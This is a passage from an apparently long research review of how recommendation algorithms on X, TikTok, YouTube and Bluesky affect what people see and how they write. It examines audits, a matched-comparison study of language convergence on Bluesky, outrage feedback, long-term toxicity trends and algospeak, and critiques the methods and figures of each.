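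X may well have changed in those years, but the two audits also used different baselines. The German audit compared appearances in the feed with the number of posts, while Huszár and colleagues compared the ranked feed with a chronological one. If a party's politicians have unusually many followers, their posts will also appear often in chronological feeds, so the German comparison would show an advantage for that party even if the ranking added nothing. The German audit also found that only 20% of posts in the default feed came from accounts the user followed, so switching to the chronological feed changes which posts appear as well as their order.

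### Automated accounts on X

Sock puppets are automated accounts that pose as users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,120 of them on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the American presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas with a fixed age, education and political outlook. The accounts used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to process every post and choose, in keeping with the persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They split their sessions equally between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed.

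| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in ranked feed, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −1% | −17% |

The changes of −6%, −4% and −1% are too small to distinguish from zero. The percentages are relative to the share in the chronological feed, so the 39% rise in toxic posts is a rise from 3.9% to about 5.4% of the feed. The ranking showed more right-leaning posts to accounts on both sides, which is hard to explain as a response to each account's own tastes.

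These results agree with Milli and colleagues on hostile content and with Huszár and colleagues on the advantage for the right. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025), another audit from the 2024 campaign, used 120 sock puppets on X and similarly found that right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure among users who did not follow them. All of these data predate the Grok-based ranking code that X released in January 2026.

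Morosini and colleagues used sock puppets to change the age, gender or location an account displayed while keeping its persona and the way it chose content the same, which researchers can't do with real users. Averaged over all personas, these changes had no clear effect. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and the effects went in different directions. An average can therefore hide differences in how the ranking treats particular groups.

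The weakness of the design is that it uses sock puppets instead of real users. These accounts were new, and their instructions encouraged them to react to at least one post in five. They also chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so X helped determine the chronological feed that served as the baseline. The comparison between feeds is sound for these accounts, but the percentages may not apply to someone who has used X for ten years.

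### TikTok in 2024 and 2026

Audits of TikTok have mostly compared accounts with different interests rather than two feeds. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 323 week-long runs of sock puppets in New York, Texas and Georgia between April and November 2024. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos that favoured one party. For the next six days, it watched whatever TikTok recommended.

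Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more content in line with their party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Differences in likes, views, shares or follower numbers did not explain these gaps, which came mainly from videos attacking the other party. Ibrahim and colleagues could classify only videos with English transcripts, 22.8% of the total, although a large sample of the others had a similar partisan mix.

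*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) later found a skew in the opposite direction. The audit ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model picked out the videos that matched each account's interests, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked them. Accounts that began with only left-wing or only right-wing videos mostly kept receiving videos from their own side, with no drift over time. Four accounts began with an equal mix of both and continued to react to both. Their political recommendations leaned heavily left and moved slightly further left, from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means every political video is left-leaning.

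Four accounts are too few to be conclusive, and Pecher and colleagues note that events in the United States at the time may explain the result. In both audits, videos opposing the party that held the White House had the advantage. An abundance of videos criticizing the government could explain both skews even if the ranking had no fixed political lean, but neither study tested this.

The number of videos TikTok showed on a polarising topic depended more on the topic than on the videos' political side. Pecher and colleagues gave 32 TikTok accounts a polarising interest and also had them react to cooking videos. Over 15 days, the eight accounts interested in American politics received a total of 5,117 political videos, and the eight interested in the flat-earth theory received 735 videos about it. Those interested in vaccines received 126 on that subject, and those interested in climate change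 received only 6, while cooking took over their feeds. Contrary to the rabbit-hole hypothesis, TikTok moved these accounts away from contested material.

Results also depend on how researchers train their accounts. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), sock puppets that only watched partisan videos did not receive meaningfully political recommendations, so the researchers had them search as well. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an analysis of real TikTok data in which likes and follows affected personalisation most. An audit that relies on watching alone may therefore understate how much TikTok personalises the feed of someone who reacts to videos.

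### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Most of these designs have no record of what a real user would have chosen without the recommender. To supply one, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined automated accounts with the viewing histories of real people. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sequence of 120 videos that a real person watched on YouTube.
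2. Have four logged-in bots watch the first 60 in the same order, so that YouTube has the same information about each bot.
3. Let one bot continue with the person's next 60 videos. The other three ignore the person's choices and follow a rule. One always takes the top recommendation beside the current video, one picks at random from the first 30 recommendations there, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
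4. Compare how partisan the two sets of videos are.

The comparison gives an estimate of what the person's choices added:

user's contribution = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the videos chosen by rule

Suppose the person's videos average 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the political centre and higher numbers are further right. If the bot following recommendations averages 0.05, the person's choices added 0.10. If the bot averages 0.20, the person's choices contributed −0.05, and the recommender was pushing further right than the person would have gone.

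Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this for 125 people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right content. The user's contribution was positive under all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content a person watched. Following recommendations alone therefore led, on average, to less partisan viewing than people chose for themselves. This held even after a person had watched several far-right videos close together.

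In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. A small share remained on the homepage after 90 videos, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

This is good evidence against a YouTube rabbit hole in early 2023, when the bots ran, but it does not cover the period before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. A more serious problem is that the person's own viewing sequence probably includes videos that YouTube had recommended. If years of recommendations had shaped someone's tastes, the method would attribute those tastes to the user. It measures what the recommender adds over the next 60 videos, given the person's tastes at the start.

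### What YouTube recommended to election sceptics

Recommendations can be milder than what a viewer would choose and still differ from one viewer to another. In *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied 361 American YouTube users between 29 October and 8 December 2020, when Donald Trump was claiming that fraud had cost him the presidential election.

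Participants logged in to their own accounts and started from a randomly assigned video. They then clicked through 20 recommendations according to a fixed rule, such as always choosing the second on the list. The rule kept participants from choosing videos by taste, while YouTube could still use their account histories. A browser extension recorded around 410 recommendations per person.

Participants who were least concerned about fraudulent ballots received about 4 recommendations for videos about election fraud, and the most concerned received about 12. These were only about 1% and 3% of all their recommendations. Among the videos that the researchers could classify, those refuting Trump's claims of fraud were the most common in every group, although the more concerned participants received relatively more that endorsed the claims or reported them neutrally. The researchers began classifying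 the videos after YouTube had removed much election misinformation, so they probably undercounted the endorsements.

These findings are compatible with those of Hosseinmardi and colleagues because the two studies used different baselines. Bisbee and colleagues compared the recommendations sceptics received with those other users received, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with each person's own choices. YouTube could recommend more fraud videos to sceptics than to other people and still recommend fewer than the sceptics would have chosen themselves.

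### From exposure to belief

Bisbee and colleagues surveyed participants after the clicking task, so the recommendations could have caused the scepticism. They think this unlikely, because participants spent little time on each video, and those who watched more fraud content, and for longer, were no more sceptical. The study therefore shows who was recommended the videos, but not whether the videos changed their beliefs.

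Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect on readers, but every participant rated tweets from both feeds in one sitting. No group saw only one feed, so the researchers could not have compared attitudes between groups a month later.

Wang and colleagues surveyed people after a full week with each feed. The chronological feed had more than three times the share of tweets with news links, but participants' trust in the news they saw on X and their ratings of its credibility did not differ significantly between the feeds. The survey asked about X and its news but did not measure whether participants had changed their minds about parties or policies.

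## Matched comparisons: do users come to write like the feeds they follow?

In May 2026, Pal and colleagues tried to find out whether people's own writing changes after months with a feed, which audits cannot show. They compared Bluesky users who had engaged with one of three feeds (News, Science and Blacksky) with similar users who had not.

The data came from Failla and Rossetti's *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024). They collected the posts of about 4 million users, roughly 81% of all accounts, from Bluesky's launch in February 2023 to 18 March 2024. They also saved the posts from 11 popular feeds.

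### Three feeds without personal ranking

Pal and colleagues call the three feeds algorithmic, and software assembles them. But unlike a recommender system, none of them appears to predict how each reader will respond.

Blacksky is a community project that centres Black users. According to Blacksky's instructions, a user joins by adding a hashtag to one post, and all their later posts enter the feed. Blacksky describes the feed as chronological, with moderators and filters determining what belongs in it. Volunteers check the credentials of scientists and science communicators who want to contribute to the Science feed, according to American Scientist's *The Burgeoning Bluesky Science Community* (2024). Any post an approved contributor marks with a test-tube emoji appears in the feed. The News feed carries headlines from verified news organisations (75 accounts in Failla and Rossetti's data).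 As described, these rules select the same posts for every reader.

Most Bluesky feeds work this way. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports that 0.09% of feeds were personalised in April 2024, and *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) reports that feed creators still commonly use keyword rules and lists of users. Bluesky's own Discover feed is an exception. The company's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* describes it as customised to what each user likes to see.

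The study therefore tests whether following a themed stream of posts changes how people write. It cannot show how engagement-based ranking affects their language.

### How Pal and colleagues built the comparison

Pal and colleagues date a user's exposure to a feed from their first engagement with it, which can be liking, reposting, quoting or commenting on a post from the feed, posting in the feed, or liking the feed itself. They use that date to divide the user's posts into a baseline period of at least 30 days and a later period.

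Controls never engaged with the feed in question, although they may have engaged with the other two. They have no date of first engagement, so Pal and colleagues gave each a placebo date, picked at random from the distribution of treated users' dates. This should stop a change across all of Bluesky from looking like an effect of the feed.

The later period did not begin on exactly the same dates in both groups. In the Science comparison, the share of users who had entered it by a given date differed between the groups by as much as 19 percentage points. Pal and colleagues report this gap as statistically insignificant. With more than 50,000 users in each group, however, even a one-point gap would be significant, so their test must have used far fewer data points. The timing matters because activity on Bluesky roughly doubled when the platform dropped its invitation requirement in February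 2024, according to Failla and Rossetti.

Pal and colleagues matched users on 520 characteristics from the baseline period, which covered how often a user posted, how long they had been on Bluesky, the 500 most common phrases of two to four words, and LIWC word categories. A classifier used these to estimate each user's propensity score. The researchers divided the range of scores into 15 bands of equal width and compared treated users with controls within each band. They dropped any band with fewer than ten users from either group.

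| | News | Blacksky | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated users | 66,113 | 94,886 | 56,355 |
| Controls | 74,850 | 100,364 | 58,943 |
| Largest baseline difference before matching | 1.375 SD | 1.678 SD | 1.348 SD |
| Largest baseline difference after matching | 0.130 SD | 0.211 SD | 0.118 SD |

Pal and colleagues accept differences below 0.15 SD. Six characteristics stayed above that limit in the Blacksky comparison and none in the other two. The 520 characteristics include 500 phrases and two activity measures, so at most 18 can be word categories, but the results cover 30. The balance check may therefore have missed the starting levels of some outcomes.

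### How the treated users' writing differed

Pal and colleagues measured style with LIWC's counts of pronouns, other function words and words about time, which depend less on a post's subject than nouns do. They averaged these counts over all the posts in a feed and measured how close each user's own counts came to that average (the feed's centroid). They call this linguistic style accommodation. Semantic convergence is the same calculation with sentence embeddings, so it mainly reflects what people write about.

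They also measured how often users repeated words, how long their words were and how many of their words fell into each LIWC category. The table gives the differences between treated users and controls in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

| Measure | News | Blacksky | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style accommodation | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Semantic convergence | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Repetition of words | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
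| Word length | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| "I" | −0.37 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| "They" | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Anger words | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Netspeak (such as "lol") | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in anger words for Science.

A *d* of 0.4 is a modest difference between two groups that mostly overlap. In adult men's height, it would be about 3 cm. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average treated user scores higher than about 66% of controls, and a randomly chosen treated user scores higher than a randomly chosen control 61% of the time. For the effect on anger words among News users, a *d* of 0.14, the second figure is 54%.

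The differences look larger as percentages. Anger words were about 36% more frequent among treated News and Blacksky users than among controls. For News, Blacksky and Science users respectively, netspeak was 47%, 32% and 38% less frequent, "they" was 52%, 67% and 38% more frequent, and "I" was 25%, 5% and 16% less frequent.

A change of topic could produce many of these shifts. Someone who used to post about their weekend and now posts about a war will write "I" less and "they" more, and will probably use more angry words, whatever their mood. This problem also partly affects style accommodation, because the measure includes pronouns.

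### Reading the feed, or caring about its subject?

Users choose whether to engage with a feed, so the selection problem applies, and matching can account only for interests they already showed in the baseline period. Suppose a woman starts to follow the war in Gaza. She likes a headline in the News feed, which makes her a treated user, and in the same week she begins to post about the war. Her posts now resemble the feed, but they might have even if she had never seen it. Failla and Rossetti counted 516 new likes for the News feed itself in October 2023, out of 1,314 total, and suspect that the war was the reason. Placebo dates can't correct for this, because a control whose date also falls in October may have no interest in the war.

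The treated users' dates also differ from the placebo dates because a treated user was active on Bluesky on the day their later period began, whereas a control's date is arbitrary and may fall in a quiet spell. If treated users then posted more, they could seem to converge on the feed without changing how they write. An average over 300 posts reflects a user's typical subject and style more reliably than an average over three, and this usually brings it closer to a broad centroid. Longer samples of text also repeat more words. As this explanation would predict, the effects on semantic convergence and on repetition follow the same order across the three feeds, with Science highest and Blacksky lowest. The effects on style accommodation follow a different order, so the number of posts is unlikely to explain all the results. Comparing an equal number of posts from every user and period would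 remove the problem.

Researchers can rarely observe when people opt in to a Bluesky feed, although Pal and colleagues argue that being able to do so is an advantage of studying the platform. *Bluesky* (2024) notes that users' bookmarked feeds are private, while their likes for a feed are public. Failla and Rossetti recorded 1,314 likes for the News feed, 2,590 for Blacksky and 4,506 for Science. Even if all these people were in the matched samples, they would make up about 2%, 3% and 8% of the treated users. The rest qualified through another action, such as liking a post that the feed had carried. Someone who follows a newspaper could like its headline in the ordinary chronological feed and count as a treated News user without ever opening the News feed.

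*Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a Bluesky feed of academic papers, suggests that users may often like a feed's posts after seeing them elsewhere. The feed's operators could see when users opened it. Of the 161,669 likes users gave to posts that had appeared in their feed, only 8,637 (about 5%) came within a minute of opening it. Some of the other likes must have come from people who read for longer than a minute, but a like is still weak evidence of where someone saw a post.

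The comparison can also underestimate the feed's effect. In February 2024 the Science feed had over 100,000 visits a day, according to American Scientist, and anyone who read it without reacting to a post could be in the control group. If reading the feed changes people's language, it changes these controls' language too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

Some treated users also wrote posts in the feed that Pal and colleagues compared them with. Those posts pull the feed's centroid towards the users who wrote them, so part of the convergence may come from comparing users with their own posts. This can't affect the averages much, because the Science feed had 1,716 authors and Blacksky 1,564, at most 3% and 2% of the treated users, and News had only 75. Leaving each user's own posts out of the centroid would settle the question.

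Reposts could be a larger problem, because any left in the data would make users who share the feed's posts look as if they had adopted its style. They make up 27% of the posts in Failla and Rossetti's dataset, where they are mixed in with each user's own posts. Pal and colleagues say the embeddings come from authored posts, which should exclude reposts, but they don't say whether the LIWC measures do too.

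Pal and colleagues matched users on their earlier writing, which strengthens their case because Eckles and Bakshy found that adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed most of the bias in their Facebook study. A general burst of activity is also unlikely to explain why the use of tentative words rose among Blacksky users but hardly changed among News users. But a new interest in each feed's subject could produce such differences. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their design "does not establish true causality", although elsewhere in the paper they write that exposure "drives" convergence.

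Studies of other outcomes don't yet provide an independent check. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026) estimates how news on social media affects wellbeing, but it is by the same four researchers and may share the weaknesses of their first study.

### Problems in the calculations

Pal and colleagues describe their method as a comparison of changes from the baseline to the later period. The formula they give compares only the later levels:

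effect = treated users' average after exposure − controls' average after exposure

Dividing this by the controls' average gives the percentage. If the formula is right, any baseline difference left after matching counts as an effect of the feed, whereas difference-in-differences would subtract it. The largest baseline difference in the News comparison was 0.13 SD, almost as large as the 0.14 SD effect on anger words.

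However, the formula cannot have produced all the published percentages. Among News users, the share of posts on a topic the researchers label "energy ethics" reportedly fell by 2,613%, but a share cannot fall by more than 100%. Word length reportedly rose by 78%, which would turn an average of 4.5 letters into 8. Perhaps the percentages compare the treated users' change with the controls' change after all. If average word length grew by 0.0100 letters among the controls and 0.0178 among the treated users, the difference would be 78% of the controls' change but too small for a reader to notice.

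Percentages can also make small changes in very rare topics look large. Posts about the White House turkey pardon rose by 3,569% among Science users, but if one post in a million had been about it before, the new rate would be only about 37 in a million. For these reasons, the *d* values are a better guide to the size of the effects than the percentages, though they depend on the same unclear choice between levels and changes.

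The claim that all three feeds make writing more formal is also doubtful. Pal and colleagues base it on the fall in netspeak and on increases in articles, prepositions, auxiliary verbs and conjunctions. But they also calculated the categorical-dynamic index, which the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues introduced in 2014 to distinguish analytical writing from personal storytelling:

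index = 30 + articles + prepositions − personal pronouns − impersonal pronouns − auxiliary verbs − conjunctions − adverbs − negations

Each term is a rate per 100 words, and a higher total means more analytical writing. Although treated users used less internet slang, they scored slightly lower on the index for all three feeds, with *d* between −0.02 and −0.04. This is because they used more auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and impersonal pronouns, which lower the index, even though they also used more articles and prepositions, which raise it.

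Pal and colleagues also used a regression to test which kinds of engagement predicted treated users' later distance from the feed. Reposting predicted a smaller distance (closer alignment) for all three feeds. Writing original posts predicted a smaller distance for Blacksky and Science but a larger one for News.

The regressions explained 68% of the variation in distance (the R-squared) for News, 73% for Blacksky and 56% for Science. The researchers take this as confirmation that engagement matters, but the predictors also include each user's distance before exposure, and people's writing is fairly stable. If the earlier and later distances had a correlation of 0.8, the earlier one would explain 64% of the variation by itself. To isolate engagement's contribution, the researchers would have to report how much R-squared rises when they add engagement to a model that already contains the starting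 distance.

### Cultivation and accommodation

Cultivation theory predicts that the difference between heavy and light viewers builds up over years. Pal and colleagues have at most 13 months of data and compare averages for one period before exposure and one after. They do not report whether the gap between treated users and controls widened from month to month, which would test the prediction more directly.

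They interpret the changes shared by all three feeds as mainstreaming, but a shift in an average does not show that users have become more alike. Suppose one user's writing is 2 units from the feed's and another's is 6. If each moves 1 unit closer, the average distance falls from 4 to 3, but the users are still 4 units apart. Mainstreaming would require the second user to move further than the first.

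Pal and colleagues predicted that Blacksky would show resonance, a strengthening of existing habits, and they find the deepest changes in emotion, reasoning and pronouns among its users. This finding depends on which words are counted, because Blacksky users changed most in words expressing certainty and in impersonal pronouns, but least in "I" and netspeak. A test of resonance would also need to compare people whose lives match the feed's content with people whose lives don't, and Failla and Rossetti did not collect users' profiles.

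Communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles and his colleagues developed, suggests a faster mechanism, in which people in conversation adjust their speech towards each other. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, confirmed this for style in Twitter conversations. Pal and colleagues propose that people accommodate to a feed in the same way, without talking to anyone in particular. Their data don't separate this well from accommodation in conversation, because commenting on a feed's posts counts as engagement, and a user who comments often may be adapting to the people they answer.

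### How newcomers adopt a community's language

Research on online forums provides longer records of people adapting to a group. The best-known study is *No Country for Old Members* (2013), in which Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Robert West and colleagues followed members of two beer-review communities. According to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), newcomers first took up the community's current language and later stopped adapting, while the community's language continued to change. A blog post on the study, *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, reports that members typically stopped adapting about a third of the way through their stay, whether it lasted one year or ten.

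The pattern does not hold everywhere. *All Who Wander* (2015) studied people who post in many communities and did not find the two phases. Users who were about to leave a community even matched its language better than those who stayed. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) studied an Instagram community that promoted eating disorders and used altered spellings. Members adopted these spellings when they joined but later returned to standard ones, while newer members moved the community's spelling further from the standard. Comparing one average from before joining with one from after could miss such a reversal.

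The evidence for early adaptation is still fairly consistent. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) reviews several studies in which newcomers' language moved closer to the community's over their first few comments. It also describes 2019 research on Reddit, where newcomers tended to match the toxicity of the community they joined, and cites this as the best evidence that communities influence users more than users influence communities. If Bluesky users adapt as quickly, some may have changed their language before their first like. The baseline would then already include part of the effect, making Pal and colleagues' estimates too small.

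Forum studies have their own selection problem, since a person in a bad temper may seek out a rude forum. They also measure how people write inside the community, where other members answer them and moderators can remove their posts. On Bluesky, nobody can post to one feed alone. Pal and colleagues therefore make a bolder claim than the forum studies do, because theirs concerns how people write to all their followers.

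### A trial that could settle the question

The easiest next step would be a placebo test on the existing data. Researchers could check whether treated users were already writing more like the feed in the weeks before they first engaged with it, or whether they also came to write more like feeds they had never engaged with. They could also replace the controls' arbitrary placebo dates with the days on which those users first liked a similar post from outside the feed.

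Only a randomised trial could separate the feed's influence from that of a new interest that arises at the same moment. Researchers could recruit people who want a news feed, then give half of them access immediately and the other half six months later. During those six months, both groups would have the interest but only one would have the feed. The researchers would then compare equal numbers of posts that participants wrote themselves with a centroid built from other people's writing. A third group could receive the same posts ordered by predicted engagement, to test whether ranking has an additional effect.

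Such a trial need not be large if the effects are as big as Pal and colleagues estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people, which is about 100 for a *d* of 0.4 and 800 for the 0.14 effect on anger words. If the offer raised use of the feed by only 30 percentage points, the intention-to-treat effects would be 30% as large, and each group would need 11 times as many people.

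A 2024 trial on Bluesky compared feed rankings, and Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports no significant change in participants' own posting under the engagement-based ranking. Gaffney and colleagues (2026) registered another trial, *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence*, which assigns users of a Bluesky news feed to one of three ranking rules. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, it is planned to run from 23 June to 23 September 2026 with about 9,000 users. Its main outcomes are exposure and engagement, but Bluesky posts are public, so researchers could also analyse what participants wrote. That analysis could compare the effects of the rankings, but it would not show the effect of following the feed, because every participant has it.

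## Long records of what people post and watch

Some studies follow the same people for months, or the same platforms for decades, without a comparison group like the one Pal and colleagues built. These studies can detect gradual changes but rarely establish what caused them.

### Likes, shares and outrage

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether Twitter users express more outrage after others reward them for it. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, half of whom had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane in 2017. The researchers used a classifier to identify tweets expressing moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust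 or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

They then tested whether users posted more outraged tweets the day after their outrage had received more likes and shares. They adjusted for how much each user tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is one extra outraged tweet every three to five days, as long as the extra feedback continues. Users who had been tweeting for longer reacted less, so the effect probably doesn't keep compounding.

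News events could produce the same pattern, because a scandal can both bring an outraged tweet many likes and keep its author outraged the next day. Brady and colleagues got similar results from a model that allowed for events on particular days, but this does not rule out the effect of stories that only some users were following.

Two experiments with 240 participants avoid this problem. On a simulated Twitter, participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants increasingly chose them. People can therefore learn which tone earns more likes, but in ordinary use they may lack the incentive these participants had to collect them.

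Neither the tweet histories nor the experiments measured the effect of ranking, and people could learn from likes on a chronological feed too. Ranking affects how many people see a post, and therefore how many can like it. It would increase outrage in this way only if it brought outraged tweets more likes than a chronological feed would, and if the people who posted them responded by expressing more outrage. Brady and colleagues have evidence for that response. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets, which makes the extra likes plausible, but neither study measured how many likes the ranking added. Even if it doubled the likes on outraged tweets, the estimate implies a rise of only 2–3% in the next day's outrage. Molly Crockett, the senior author of Brady and colleagues' study, went further in comments quoted by the British Psychological Society, calling the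 amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model".

Outraged language is also an imperfect measure of how outraged people feel. In a later survey, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets. Readers consistently judged the users to be more outraged than the users said they had been.

### Toxic comments before and after ranked feeds

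If ranking made people rude, conversations from before ranked feeds should have been more polite. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared about 500 million comments posted on eight platforms over 34 years. The oldest came from Usenet, a network of text discussion groups with no engagement-based ranking. The study counted a comment as toxic if Google's Perspective classifier scored its toxicity above 0.6 out of 1.

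| Comments | Years | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet, general talk | 1989–2005 | 6% |
| Usenet, politics | 1992–2005 | 8% |
| Usenet, news | 1992–2005 | 9% |
| YouTube, news | 2006–2022 | 7% |
| Facebook, news | 2009–2016 | 6% |
| Twitter, news | 2020–2022 | 7% |
| Reddit, news | 2018 | 9% |
| Gab, main feed | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Voat, politics | 2014–2020 | 19% |

Usenet was about as toxic as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Gab and Voat, which had little moderation, had the highest rates of toxic comments. On almost every platform, longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments, although conversations did not generally become more toxic as they went on. More toxic comments did not attract more likes. This is consistent with Brady and colleagues' findings on outrage, because people can express outrage politely and not all rude comments express outrage.

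The Usenet figures show that people can be this hostile without a ranked feed. They can't rule out an effect of ranking, because the platforms also differ in their users, topics and moderation. Suppose ranking raised the toxic share of comments from 8% to 12%, and moderators then deleted half of the toxic ones. The remaining share would be about 6%, lower than on Usenet, even though ranking had increased toxicity by half. The classifier may also miss insults that were common in 1992 but are rarely used now.

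### Shorter comments and smaller vocabularies

Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of linguistic simplification on social media platforms over time*, analysed about 300 million English comments from the same eight platforms. They tracked the average number of different words per comment in nine sets of comments that covered enough years. The average fell in seven sets, including all three from Usenet, but not in those from Twitter and YouTube. Twitter may be an exception because it doubled its length limit to 280 characters in 2017.

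Much of this decline simply reflects shorter comments. The ratio of different words to total words stayed fairly stable, so people were mainly writing less each time. To measure vocabulary in a way that depends less on length, Di Marco and colleagues used Yule's K:

K = 10,000 × [Σ V(*i*) × (*i* ÷ N)² − 1 ÷ N]

Here N is the number of words in the text and V(*i*) is the number of different words that appear exactly *i* times. In a ten-word comment with no repeated words, K is 10,000 × (10 × 0.01 − 0.1) = 0. If one word appears twice and the other eight appear once each, K is 10,000 × (8 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.04 − 0.1) = 200. A higher K means a less varied vocabulary.

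K, the measure of complexity, was higher in more recent comments, but the relationship was very weak. The researchers used a regression to predict a comment's year from its K and its platform. A one-unit increase in K, on their standardised scale, went with a date about a month later on Facebook and three days later on Twitter. The model explained 87% of the variation in dates, but mostly because the platforms were active at different times. The Usenet comments, for example, all date from before 2006.

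Di Marco and colleagues conclude that platforms have little influence on the complexity of language, but they also suggest, without testing it, that ranking favours simple, emotional language and could speed up the trend towards simpler language. Ranked feeds cannot have started a trend that predates them, but they could still have accelerated it. To test this, researchers would have to compare the trend's slope on one platform before and after that platform introduced ranking.

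Research on early Twitter also found that language changed while the feed was still chronological. *Spatio-Temporal Variation of Conversational Utterances on Twitter* reports that messages in conversations became much shorter within a few years, and cites evidence of similar shortening over two centuries. *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media* (Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues, 2014) used 107 million tweets to trace how new words spread between American cities. Words spread more readily between cities that were close together or demographically similar, and racial similarity mattered most.

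### Algospeak

Algospeak is the use of altered spellings or substitute words, such as "unalive" for "kill", to avoid suppression by a platform's software. If people choose such words because they expect the ranking to demote the usual ones, then ranking affects language even if it never does so.

Many accounts of algospeak rely on examples. An essay by Human Journey, for instance, says that algorithms favour slang that could reach the most people. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey of research on how software handles misspelled text, describes algospeak as slang that online communities developed to avoid censorship. These descriptions are plausible, but they don't show how common the practice is or how much of it is a response to ranking.

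There is more direct evidence that people respell words to get past filters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined chat on Roblox, a gaming platform whose filter replaces forbidden words with hash signs. After the filter blocked a message, some users sent it again with letters changed or punctuation added. These users could see that their message had been blocked, but a user whose post gets few views cannot easily tell whether the ranking demoted it, whether a particular word caused this, or whether readers weren't interested.

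*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven language models on 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation, created for the study with five levels of disguised wording. Heavier disguise made the messages harder to detect, but also harder to understand. This suggests a limit on how far people can alter a word and still be understood, although human readers who know a community's slang may understand more than the models did.

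If users now disguise more of their insults to evade automated moderation than they did in the 1990s, a toxicity classifier applied to long records will underestimate recent toxicity. To isolate the role of ranking, researchers could post the same message in standard and disguised spellings, compare how many people see each version, and check whether users go back to the standard spelling when a platform says it has stopped demoting that spelling.

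### The dispute over radicalisation on YouTube

Most of the evidence on drift towards extremes comes from YouTube. The first large study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), used 72 million comments on 349 channels. The researchers sorted the channels into mainstream media and three other groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and sex differences, often opposing progressive views. "Alt-lite" channels hinted at sympathy for white-nationalist ideas while disowning them, and "Alt-right" channels promoted them.

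About 1.25 million people commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in 2017. Among those the researchers could still trace in 2018, about 12% commented on at least one Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on mainstream media. That 12% was just over 60,000 people, or about 5% of the original 1.25 million. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos.

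This is solid evidence that many people's commenting moved in that direction, but their tastes may not have changed. By early 2016, Alt-right channels had published only a little over 20% of their videos in the dataset, while Alt-lite channels had published nearly 40% of theirs. So someone who had always liked both would probably have found the milder Alt-lite channels first.

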